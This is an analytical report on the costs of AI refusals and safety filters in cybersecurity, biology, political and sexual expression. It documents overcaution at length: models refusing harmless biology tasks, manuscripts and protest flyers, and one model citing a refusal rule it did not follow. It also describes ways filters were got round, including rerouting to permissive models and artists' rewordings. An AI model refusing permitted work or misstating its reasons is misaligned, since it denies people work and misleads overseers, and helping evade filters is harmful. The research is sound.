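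In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over one of AISI's small, weakly defended simulated company networks from start to finish. AISI soon reported that GPT-5.5 had done so as well. On December 1, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that in every run they completed, both OpenAI models had compromised a hardened network with no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in, had never succeeded.

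As in the Kimi K3 comparison, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The conditions were also easier than in a real attack, because a setup error gave the models extra access at the start and nobody was defending the network. As AISI said of its earlier test networks, the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, though alarms might have got a real intruder thrown out. Even so, a $168 attack should worry a company whose security depends on attackers being scarce and expensive.

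For attacks this difficult, *q* is probably still high. If open-weight models stay as far behind as they were in the summer, they will catch up in the first half of 2027, though AISI warned that the past gap did not show whether they would repeat the biggest recent advances. Defenders can make full use of the time before then only if the filters let them use the newest models to search for weaknesses in their own systems.

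Attackers are already using AI without waiting for the newest models. The security company Sysdig said in July that it had documented the first ransomware attack run entirely by AI, though Sysdig sells protection against such attacks. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said AI-assisted attacks had shown "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted models.

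The open models support the critics' case, because a filter on Fable 5 does nothing to stop someone from using GLM-5.2. But a buyer of a stolen or resold account may look like a legitimate customer, so the filter has to judge what the buyer asks for, which supports the providers' case. If providers relaxed their filters for every customer in good standing, resold accounts would become more valuable to criminals.

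The NCSC also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. One explanation is that filters on the best models are forcing attackers to use simpler methods. Another is that simple methods are enough against badly protected systems, in which case strict filters on the best models prevent few of today's attacks while slowing down the people repairing those systems. Investigators could help to distinguish between these explanations by recording which model each attacker used and whether a hosted model had refused them first.

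## Biological and medical research

Fable 5's filters affected biologists as well as programmers. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Two months later, it narrowed the filter for patients, students and doctors but kept it for much professional research.

### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

The filter on earlier Claude models covered only a short list of questions about biological weapons. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it said it was no longer certain that such a narrow filter was enough. It was worried about well-funded groups seeking help with dangerous experiments, and its models had become much better at practical science. It therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

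In one test, Anthropic asked models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, a type of virus used to carry gene therapies into patients' cells. Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained it for the task. This skill is useful for developing gene therapies, but Anthropic fears it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Predicting shell assembly is still far from designing such a virus, since Anthropic itself calls it the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting.

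Harmful and beneficial work can also look the same. In its August announcement, Anthropic points out that scientists who make live vaccines must grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, came from research on components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. A filter that blocks every request about isolating such toxins would have blocked requests from that project too.

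Anthropic could instead have held Fable 5 back for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter. Biologists would have been using Opus 4.8 either way, so they lost very little compared with a delay, but they may have lost a lot compared with full access. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. The company also says Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster, which would shorten a project by 9% if those parts took up a tenth of it.

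Outside testers saw the filter's effect immediately. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all of the firm's biology and cybersecurity questions. Silicon Canals quotes Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had recently joined Anthropic, as calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

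### The August update

Anthropic trains its biology filter on what it calls a constitution, a set of rules about what to allow and block. For the August 7 update, staff rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. Staff then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the filter and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use requests.

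The 85% fall in biology fallbacks came mainly from everyday questions. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and give doctors more support with clinical work. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic said that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

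A large overall drop in fallbacks can leave some users no better off. Suppose that of every 1,000 biology fallbacks, 850 came from health and education questions and 150 from professional research. Eliminating only the 850 would cut fallbacks by 85%, but a virologist's research questions would trigger them as often as before.

It is also unclear how much risk Anthropic accepted in return for fewer fallbacks. The update lets Fable 5 answer more of the requests in the safety margin, which Anthropic attributes to a filter that better distinguishes benign requests from dual-use ones. A less sensitive filter could produce the same drop in fallbacks, but it would let through more of the dangerous requests. Anthropic hasn't published the share of dangerous requests that the old and new filters miss, so outsiders can't tell which explanation accounts for the drop.

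The next release kept the division between general and professional use. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 became generally available at the start of September, while Mythos 5.1 stayed limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a consultancy's guide, explains that biology requests on Fable 5.1 could still fall back to Opus 5, and that researchers could seek looser safeguards only by invitation. It advises laboratories to record which model they used and every fallback, so that others can reproduce their analyses.

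### When a high refusal rate means a poor filter

A filter that refuses most biology questions may look safe, but it is only useful if it distinguishes dangerous questions from harmless ones. *Youden's J*, a statistic from medical testing, measures this:

*J* = share of risky prompts refused + share of harmless prompts answered − 1

A perfect filter scores 1. A filter that refuses everything scores 0 because it answers no harmless prompts. A filter that refuses nothing or decides at random also scores 0. A negative score means the filter refuses harmless prompts more often than risky ones.

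Imagine two filters that each receive 100 risky and 100 harmless prompts.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Risky prompts refused | 95 | 80 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 90 | 5 |
| Overall refusal rate | 92.5% | 42.5% |
| Youden's *J* | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Filter A refuses more than twice as many prompts, but it treats risky and harmless ones almost alike.

Real models differ in the same way. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 141 prompts about designing and analysing proteins, in 47 sets of three that keep the task the same but make the target more dangerous. In one set, they ask for a molecule that binds tightly to a human protein, then to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, then to a bacterial toxin on the US select-agent list. In May 2026 they sent each prompt five times to 19 models and had AI judges classify the answers.

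Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The table shows seven of the models. The last column covers 15 prompts that openly ask for something harmful, instead of the dual-use prompts.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | All prompts refused | *J* | *J* with openly harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
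| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Kimi K2.6 refused the most prompts and barely distinguished between them. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh in refusals and first in *J*. Some models' figures depend on how the paper counts empty or off-topic answers. DeepSeek R1's refusal rate on harmless prompts is 0.4% in one part of the paper and 11.9% in another, but the strictest models' rates hardly change.

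*J* gives both kinds of mistake the same weight, so it can't fully settle which filter is better. If the risky prompts in the first example come from malicious users, switching from Filter B to Filter A stops 15 more of every 100 malicious requests and blocks 85 more of every 100 harmless ones. Under the provider's rule, with *H* ten million times *B*, and if attackers have no substitutes, A is the better choice as long as fewer than about 1.8 million harmless requests arrive for each malicious one. If only one attacker in a hundred lacks a substitute, the limit falls to about 18,000.

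### A stricter Opus

Opus 4.7 refused harmless prompts more than twice as often as Opus 4.6. It usually refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and 21 of those were harmless. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression because the new model caught no more dual-use prompts than the old one.

The wider safety margin clearly burdens legitimate users, but its benefit hasn't been measured. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the benchmark could not show an improvement. The researchers also didn't disguise any dangerous requests, so the test can't show whether a wider margin catches people who do.

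Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models (2,218 of 2,223) carried the same policy label, which suggests that they came from the company's filter and not from the models themselves. The filter seems to respond to the type of task as well as to alarming words. On harmless human proteins, the four Claude models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure, 33.9% of requests to design a binding molecule and 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. This pattern is consistent with a filter that is stricter about answers that someone could use directly in a laboratory. The high refusal rates for design requests are a problem for drug developers, whose work consists largely of such tasks.

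Telling the models who was asking made little difference. The researchers repeated 36 of the prompts on five models under different standing instructions, one of which said that the user was a credentialed researcher doing approved work. The two Claude models' overall refusal rates varied by at most 7 percentage points, and both models refused every borderline and dual-use prompt regardless of the instructions. The other three models' rates varied by 27 to 87 points, mainly because of an instruction to refuse if in doubt.

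### Hazards hidden in ordinary tasks

Scientists increasingly ask AI agents to carry out whole analyses using attached data files. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle such work. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 "red-team" tasks, which are fictional requests with a hazard concealed in the data. In one red-team task, the user asks how to produce a protein whose sequence is in an attached file. The protein is a toxin, which an agent can discover only by examining the sequence.

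The researchers ran every task three times on 16 combinations of a model and the software that controls it. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks, and between 1% and 62% of the tasks with a hidden hazard. Almost all of them refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. A filter that refused 74% of routine tasks and 62% of hazardous ones would have a *J* of 0.62 + 0.26 − 1 = −0.12, slightly worse than tossing a coin.

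Most of the blocks came from the providers' filters, before the agent had done any reasoning. With GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model declined 4%.

The two refusal rates rose and fell together across the combinations, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect match). Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that wording triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation is weak evidence for that, because filters that assessed the biology accurately but differed in strictness would produce the same pattern. The higher refusal rate for legitimate work is better evidence, but the specialists chose routine tasks that often contained words such as "pathogen" and wrote the hazardous ones to avoid them. The benchmark shows that current filters can fail this way, but they might make far fewer errors on a real laboratory's requests.

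Wintermute and colleagues hope that agents will do better if they can examine the biology before deciding, and tested this by asking agents to judge whether each task was acceptable. GPT-5.5 and Grok caught between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hidden hazards, compared with 13% when they were simply told to do the work. But GPT-5.5 itself rejected 20% of the routine tasks in one of these set-ups, up from 4%. Asking it to look for danger may have made it more cautious in general without making it much better at finding real threats. Providers' filters blocked so many runs that these figures rest on a small sample.

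### What the benchmarks count as a mistake

The two benchmarks score refusals of some similar requests in opposite ways. One of the routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal is a request for peptides that bind to a cobra toxin, which is how researchers look for antivenoms, so a refusal counts against the filter. RefusalBench has a very similar request, for a molecule that binds to a bacterial toxin, but refusing it raises the model's *J*.

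For this reason, the version of *J* that uses openly harmful prompts may be fairer to models that assist with defensive research. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rises from 0.13 to 0.92 on that version, although the model did no better at telling the matched prompts apart. Weidener and colleagues prefer the matched prompts because they are harder to tell apart. To decide which standard is right, specialists would have to judge whether refusing each prompt was justified, which the RefusalBench team left for later.

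Companies that use AI in biology wrote both benchmarks and would benefit if providers refused less. RefusalBench's researchers all work at Applied Scientific Intelligence, and BioSecBench-Refusal comes mainly from LatchBio and American Wetware. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of American Wetware describes using the leading models for bioengineering as a daily "experience of frustration". Other researchers can check RefusalBench's main results because its prompts and code are public, but BioSecBench-Refusal's team released only two example tasks, to avoid spreading hazardous material.

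The results are broadly consistent with other work. Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.3% of RefusalBench's harmless prompts and failed to answer about 24% of those in BioTIER, which came from a biosecurity organisation.

Neither benchmark tested Fable 5, but both are relevant to its fallback model, Opus 4.8, which took over most of its biology questions at launch. The Opus models, including Opus 4.8, were the strictest in BioSecBench-Refusal, so a scientist whose question Fable 5 handed over could have been refused a second time.

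### What researchers describe

Individual accounts show how these refusals affect researchers' work, though not how often they occur. One researcher was responding to the Nigerian government's call for vaccines against Lassa fever, which had returned in the country. The researcher planned to use the genetic diversity of local strains to choose fragments of the virus that might train the immune system. ChatGPT and Claude treated parts of the work as sensitive and limited their answers. DeepSeek helped with the design, and the researcher now has fragments ready to test.

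The account fits the benchmark results, since DeepSeek's two models refused less than 1% of RefusalBench's prompts. It doesn't show that the hosted models made a simple mistake, because laboratories handle Lassa virus at the highest level of containment, which would put it in RefusalBench's dual-use group. The Claude models refused every prompt in that group. It is also not yet known whether the fragments DeepSeek helped design will work. But the refusals affected someone trying to protect people from a disease that is common where they live, and a more permissive model was available to anyone with worse intentions.

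A biomedical researcher from Brazil was relying on Codex to work through the night before an August deadline when it stopped with a warning about biological research. The researcher asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed and got the same warning. They described this on OpenAI's forum in the thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, adding that they had reported a similar problem a year earlier and were thinking of cancelling their subscription. They also objected that verified access favours large institutions over ordinary academics, particularly in countries where equipment and software are already harder to obtain.

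Several replies came from people who described the same difficulty, though nobody has checked their identities or full prompts. A virologist in Taiwan had asked whether the acidity inside a cell changes while an enterovirus multiplies in it, and blamed the block on the words "virus" and "replication". Their university had no institutional account for requesting access, and they said the policy was forcing them to use other AI services. Another user couldn't get a finished manuscript checked for spelling. Blocking a request like that prevents very little harm, because the manuscript already contains the science.

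A diabetes researcher complained that an extra check slowed down every exchange and planned to go back to Claude when their patience ran out. Claude was strict in both benchmarks, so they may have found the same problem there. Users who switch between two cautious providers may not get their answers, though switching doesn't weaken biosecurity.

### The research Anthropic blocked

The best evidence for strict filters comes from Anthropic's report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and it withheld the names of their institutions and countries.

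In the first case, the filter blocked a grant application for research that would make chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. A military research institute was due to carry out the work. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. After the blocks, the platform's developer built a system that sent sensitive questions to more permissive models, and the chikungunya research continued. Claude wrote much of the system's code after the developer described it as a way to reduce over-refusal.

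This case supports both sides of the argument. The filter flagged a project that most biosecurity experts would want to examine closely, and it stopped Claude from helping with the application. But the researchers could switch to another model, as the Lassa researcher did, and Claude later helped edit some of the project's papers.

The second case gives clearer evidence that filters can limit what a user gains. A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on stronger models blocked this kind of work, so all the exchanges took place on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models provided mainly clerical help with study design and data analysis. The researcher still finished with a plan, but it was probably less sophisticated than one Opus 5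 would have produced.

The filters did not stop the other three projects. In about an hour, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, which proposed to weaken a virus. Two other scientists redesigned venoms and toxins largely without interruption, because the filter on the models they used was meant to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds. Anthropic concludes that a filter alone cannot prevent the harm from such research while allowing its benefits, because it can't detect a user's intent. The company therefore wants to offer its strongest biological abilities only to users it has vetted.

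Outsiders can't verify these accounts, which support a policy Anthropic already had. But the company also reports a figure that weakens its case. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A filter that blocked all biology would mostly have blocked legitimate work, even in a group Anthropic had reason to suspect.

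None of the biological cases involved Fable 5. Its wide margin may have deterred such users, or they may never have tried it. The report therefore can't show whether blocking almost all biology prevented more harm than a narrower filter would have.

### Lost and altered research

Nobody seems to have measured how much research AI refusals have prevented or changed. Both benchmarks count refusals of test tasks, and neither measures whether real projects get done. Weidener and colleagues suggest estimating next how often refusals stop a realistic chain of protein-design steps. They cite a study by Cai and colleagues in which three of six leading models refused every task in a test of protein-design tools. A scientist refused by one of those models would probably try one of the other three, so even a total refusal may delay a project by an afternoon without ending it.

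When overbroad refusals change research rather than stop it, the effect could be harder to notice. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only partial answers to 64.3% of RefusalBench's dual-use prompts, leaving out some of the substance and adding warnings. A scientist who doesn't know what is missing may build on an incomplete protocol. Other scientists may choose projects their AI tools will help with, which would move effort away from research on viruses and toxins without anyone complaining.

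The August update is a poor natural experiment for this purpose because it mainly opened Fable 5 to health and education questions. Anthropic could learn more from its programme for vetted biologists. If more laboratories qualify than it can admit at once, it could admit them in random order and compare the early group with those still waiting. The comparison should cover how many designs and analyses each laboratory finished, which projects it dropped and what other models it used. If the waiting laboratories finished just as much with an open-weight model, the filter would have hindered them little, and it would probably not have delayed a capable attacker for long either.

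## Political, sexual and creative expression

Providers have much less reason to refuse a request for a protest flyer or an erotic poem than a question about viruses, because a flyer or poem can't cause an epidemic. AI models still refuse some political and sexual requests. The best measurements concern political criticism and come from tests of the models. Evidence about users comes mainly from two small studies, one of queer artists and one of people looking for sexual and reproductive health information.

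### Flyers and limericks about world leaders

The Oversight Board is a panel of experts that reviews Meta's decisions about posts on its platforms. Meta funds it through a trust that the company doesn't control. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* describes the board's work on AI as part of an attempt to broaden the board's influence, so the board has some interest in finding a problem.

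The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March, using seven requests. Two asked for critical material, either a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether to support a leader, and two asked the model to justify violence or write a limerick about it.

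Each request concerned a leader or institution in one of ten countries. Five of them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) have no such laws or hardly enforce them. The researchers sent every prompt five times and collected 13,524 answers.

The models refused to produce critical material in 14% of cases for the permissive countries and 34% for the restrictive ones. A flyer or limerick that praised its target or stayed neutral also counted as a refusal.

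| Model | Refusals, permissive countries | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all ten models | 14% | 34% |

The average also includes GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1, which refused more than half of the requests about the permissive countries. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and limerick, so a developer can evidently build a capable model that writes them.

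The gap between restrictive and other countries appeared only for critical material. For both groups, models refused 41% of the opinion requests and more than 90% of the requests involving violence. After allowing for differences between models, countries and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive countries. The size of the gap is uncertain because the test covered only ten countries, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27.

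Local law doesn't fully explain which requests the models refuse. Taiwan protects political speech, yet the models refused about 24% of requests to criticise its authorities, compared with 11% for the other four permissive countries. Turkey punishes critics, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five flyers about President Erdogan, while refusing all five about the King of Cambodia. The models may be reacting to how sensitive a subject seems in their training text, which would only partly match the law.

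Some of the refusals may be meant to protect the user. The flyer prompt mentioned a protest in the country concerned, and carrying a flyer against the Thai king in Bangkok risks prison. When models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 57% of their answers mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive countries. A protester in Bangkok presumably knows the danger better than the model does, but a warning would be reasonable.

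This weakens the Board's most striking claim, that the models restrict speech in free countries. The Board gives the example of people in Brisbane who want to protest against events in China or Saudi Arabia. The researchers sent their requests from Australia, but the prompts didn't mention it, and the flyer prompt placed the protest in the restrictive country. The limerick prompt is fairer evidence for the claim because it didn't mention a protest. Models refused to write the limericks less often than the flyers.

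Users can't rely on the reasons the models give for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined most requests for a flyer about Erdogan, at one point citing a rule against such material about any political figure, "regardless of country". But it wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. A user who believed the stated rule would have no reason to suspect that the model treats leaders differently.

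### How one model's refusals could spread

The Board worries most about *foundation models*, general-purpose models that other companies build products on. The same model might run a bank's customer service, a coding assistant and a creative writing app. If the model won't criticise a certain king, all of these products may have the same restriction. The companies that sell them may struggle to override it, and their customers may not know which model they are using.

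The mechanism is plausible, but the Board didn't test any of these products. It tested models directly, with the cloud companies' optional content filters switched off and a standing instruction to follow the user's instructions exactly. A product's own instructions and filters could raise or lower the refusal rate. Many products would also never receive such a request, since few people would ask a bank's chatbot to write a protest flyer. Researchers could check how far the restrictions spread by sending the same prompts through several writing apps built on one model.

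The Board didn't study users either. Its results show that some people would get a refusal if they made these requests, but not how many people make them or what they do next.

### Chinese models and Chinese politics

Chinese law explicitly requires AI companies to restrict political content. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require them to uphold "core socialist values", and providers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before launch. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested four Chinese and five US models from 2023 and 2025 on 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally asking each question 100 times.

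When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The US models refused between 0% and 2.8%. Pan and Xu repeated the questions in English to test whether the Chinese models refused more because they had learned from heavily censored text. Refusals fell, but by much less than the gap between Chinese and US models. That gap also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, which counts against the explanation that the Chinese models were just less capable.

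Pan and Xu caution that they haven't proved regulation caused the refusals. The ChatGLM version they tested came out before the 2023 rules and refused least, which fits that explanation. But it is only one model, and its academic origins could also account for the difference.

Counting refusals also misses false answers. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. Some of these errors may have been ordinary mistakes, and BaiChuan and ChatGLM did no worse than the GPT models. Still, someone who has never heard of Liu would be better off with a refusal, which at least shows that information is missing.

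The two studies give different impressions of US models because they tested different kinds of requests. Pan and Xu mostly asked for information, which the US models nearly always gave. The Oversight Board asked for material attacking a leader, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused more of these requests than either DeepSeek model when they concerned restrictive countries. The studies also used different model versions, so they can't show that any one model would explain who Liu was and then refuse to write a flyer supporting him.

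Text influenced by a government can shift a US model's answers toward that government's views when used in training, even if the model refuses nothing. Tang (2026), in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, describes a study published in *Nature* in May on the effect of state-influenced training text. ChatGPT said that China is not generally considered a democracy when asked in English, but that it depends on the definition when asked in Chinese. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence the models.

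### Queer artists and an image filter

A filter aimed at pornography can also block art about bodies and relationships. For *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues gave 13 queer artists in the US unlimited access to GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3 for five weeks in 2024. The group included poets, painters, sculptors and a crochet artist. The artists met in weekly online workshops, and the researchers logged their prompts.

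DALL-E 3 rejected 401 of the artists' 2,092 image prompts, or 19%. This rate is a poor estimate of what most artists would experience, because many participants were deliberately trying to break the models. One artist reported being unable to generate a bare-breasted sphinx in the style of Gustave Moreau, who painted such sphinxes himself. GPT-4 refused another artist's request to make a homoerotic poem more explicit. That artist also prompted DALL-E 3 with the single word "intimacy" 24 times. The filter blocked five attempts, and none of the resulting images showed a same-sex couple.

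The missing couples were a bias in the model's output, and removing the filter wouldn't have fixed it. Removing the filter also wouldn't have fixed the bias the artists complained about, that DALL-E 3 made everything symmetrical and polished. One artist used GPT-4 to write and repeatedly refine prompts for something uglier, without success.

The logs show how the artists got around the filter. It rejected "cop" and "police" but accepted "police officer", so one artist started from the accepted phrase and added words until she had a picture critical of the police. Another asked for "two loaves of bread" in the style of Tom of Finland, who drew homoerotic cartoons. Others resubmitted the same prompt. Of the 2,092 attempts, 1,499 used a prompt that appeared more than once. Some artists probably repeated prompts because they wanted more pictures, but the artist who wanted the sphinx sent one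 prompt three times because the filter had rejected the first two attempts.

The restrictions changed at least one artist's work. After weeks of trouble with erotic material, the artist who had tried "intimacy" decided that GPT-4 was "made for work" and used it to write a pitch for an imaginary queer technology company. This resembles the conformity that Penney's theory predicts. But the pitch also mocked the model and came from a workshop about the model's limits, so this case is weak evidence that artists give up erotic subjects in their normal work.

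Taylor and colleagues also looked for words that predicted a rejection. "Female" was linked to rejected prompts and "male" to accepted ones, which fits the artists' complaint that the filter made women harder to depict. But the words linked to rejection also included "banana" and "milk". The analysis kept repeated prompts, so a few people's experiments could have strongly influenced the list. The study had no comparison group of other artists, so it can't show that the filter blocked queer art more often than similar straight art.

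### Questions about abortion and miscarriage

*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* is based on interviews with 14 women and four non-binary people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Half lived in states that ban abortion. The researchers chose people with varied backgrounds and levels of concern about privacy, so the numbers don't represent chatbot users in general.

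Fifteen of the 18 participants deliberately left out details such as their name, age or symptoms. One said she wanted to ask Microsoft's Copilot about miscarriage but didn't, because she did not want to share that information. Another kept her questions vague and accepted vague answers. A third created a separate account and used private browsing and a VPN to ask about period cramps.

Participants were more cautious about abortion. Six of the nine in states with bans said they would avoid asking a chatbot about it, mainly because they feared prosecution. Four of the nine in other states also said they would avoid asking, some of whom preferred other sources. One of the participants in those states said an innocent question about abortion could look incriminating if she later had a miscarriage.

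Refusals played only a small part in these decisions. Some participants thought a chatbot would avoid questions about abortion by telling them to see a doctor, but the researchers didn't test whether it would. One participant who expected this had nonetheless asked Gemini when to worry about bleeding during an abortion at home.

### Private censorship or a company's choice?

Writers disagree about whether refusals like these amount to censorship. El Touny (2026) argues in *Silenced by Design* that they do, starting from a personal experience in which Copilot refused to summarise a magazine article and a think-tank report on Israel's use of AI in the Gaza war, though both were freely available online. Copilot cited "blocked content" and refused again when El Touny repeated the request later. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all provided summaries.

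El Touny traces such refusals to companies' fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. US law protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it may not protect companies from liability for what their own models write. Refusing is therefore safer for a company than defending a controversial answer. El Touny compares the result to earlier censorship, such as the Catholic Church's index of banned books, because in both cases a powerful institution decides what people may know. El Touny accepts that models should refuse malicious requests and that companies have legitimate interests, but thinks those interests shouldn't give them control over public knowledge.

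The argument about incentives is reasonable, but the Copilot case doesn't show that Microsoft meant to hide anything. The filter may have reacted to descriptions of violence, and Copilot's explanation is no more reliable than the ones in the Oversight Board's test. Another of El Touny's examples looks more like an error than a policy, because ChatGPT refused a question about the US government's AI Action Plan, then answered it after the user reworded it.

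The opposing view is that a company may lawfully decide what its product will write, since it isn't the government. A refusal also leaves the user free to speak. Someone who can't get a limerick from Claude can write one, and El Touny could still read the article, whereas a banned book was meant to be unavailable to everyone. Other providers also compete for the same users, and three of them gave El Touny a summary. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer the Board requested.

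This answer works well for flyers, which are easy to write without help, but less well for an artist who can't draw the picture in their head or a patient who can't afford a doctor. El Touny points out that some people have access only to Copilot because of their employer or country. Competition also can't correct a restriction that users don't notice, such as a false answer about Liu Xiaobo.

Government pressure complicates the case for leaving the matter to companies. If a US company limits criticism of the Thai king because it fears Thai law, its private choice extends Thailand's censorship to other countries. The Board calls this possibility "censorship-by-proxy", but it couldn't determine why the models refused. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, treats the Board's findings as a real problem but considers a related concern of the US Federal Trade Commission speculative.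 In July, the commission proposed a policy on companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers. A company that faces pressure from several governments may find it safest to refuse political requests altogether.

Both sides also make assumptions about users that these studies can't confirm. El Touny argues that vague refusals push people into workarounds, and the artists' logs do contain reworded and repeated versions of blocked prompts. Nobody has shown that refusals make people less willing to criticise a government, because neither the Oversight Board nor Pan and Xu observed any users. The market argument depends on people switching tools when they meet a refusal. The artists' study couldn't test this because it recorded only what the artists did with the two OpenAI models it supplied. A better test would recruit people who already write political or erotic material,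 let them use whatever tools they like, and record both their prompts and the work they finish.

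## Ways to reduce the cost

The simplest remedy for refusals to write protest flyers is to have models write the flyers, as Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast already do. Providers can't simply allow answers that might help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers, so they need a way to help legitimate users more than attackers.

### Answering in part

Before GPT-5, OpenAI's reasoning models learned to judge whether a request was acceptable, then answer it in full or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows how much that judgement depended on wording. The researchers asked an older model, o3, for the battery, current and wiring needed to set off a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away. It gave full specifications when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when a request for the same information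 began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

OpenAI's replacement, *safe-completion* training, judges the answer instead of the request. The model learns to answer in full, to give general guidance without operational detail, or to decline with a reason and some alternatives. It then practises on sample requests. Each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and earns the reward

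*r* = *h·s*.

A clearly dangerous answer has a safety score of *s* = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. Suppose a general answer is completely safe and scores 0.6 for helpfulness. A fully helpful answer (*h* = 1) then gets a higher reward only if its safety score is above 0.6. A bare refusal is also safe, but if it scores 0.1 for helpfulness, its reward is only 0.1, so the model learns to write the general answer instead.

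To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. Outside reviewers compared the models' answers to prompts from ChatGPT users. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. On 620 biology prompts, an automated grader rated the two equally safe and scored the safe-completion model about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

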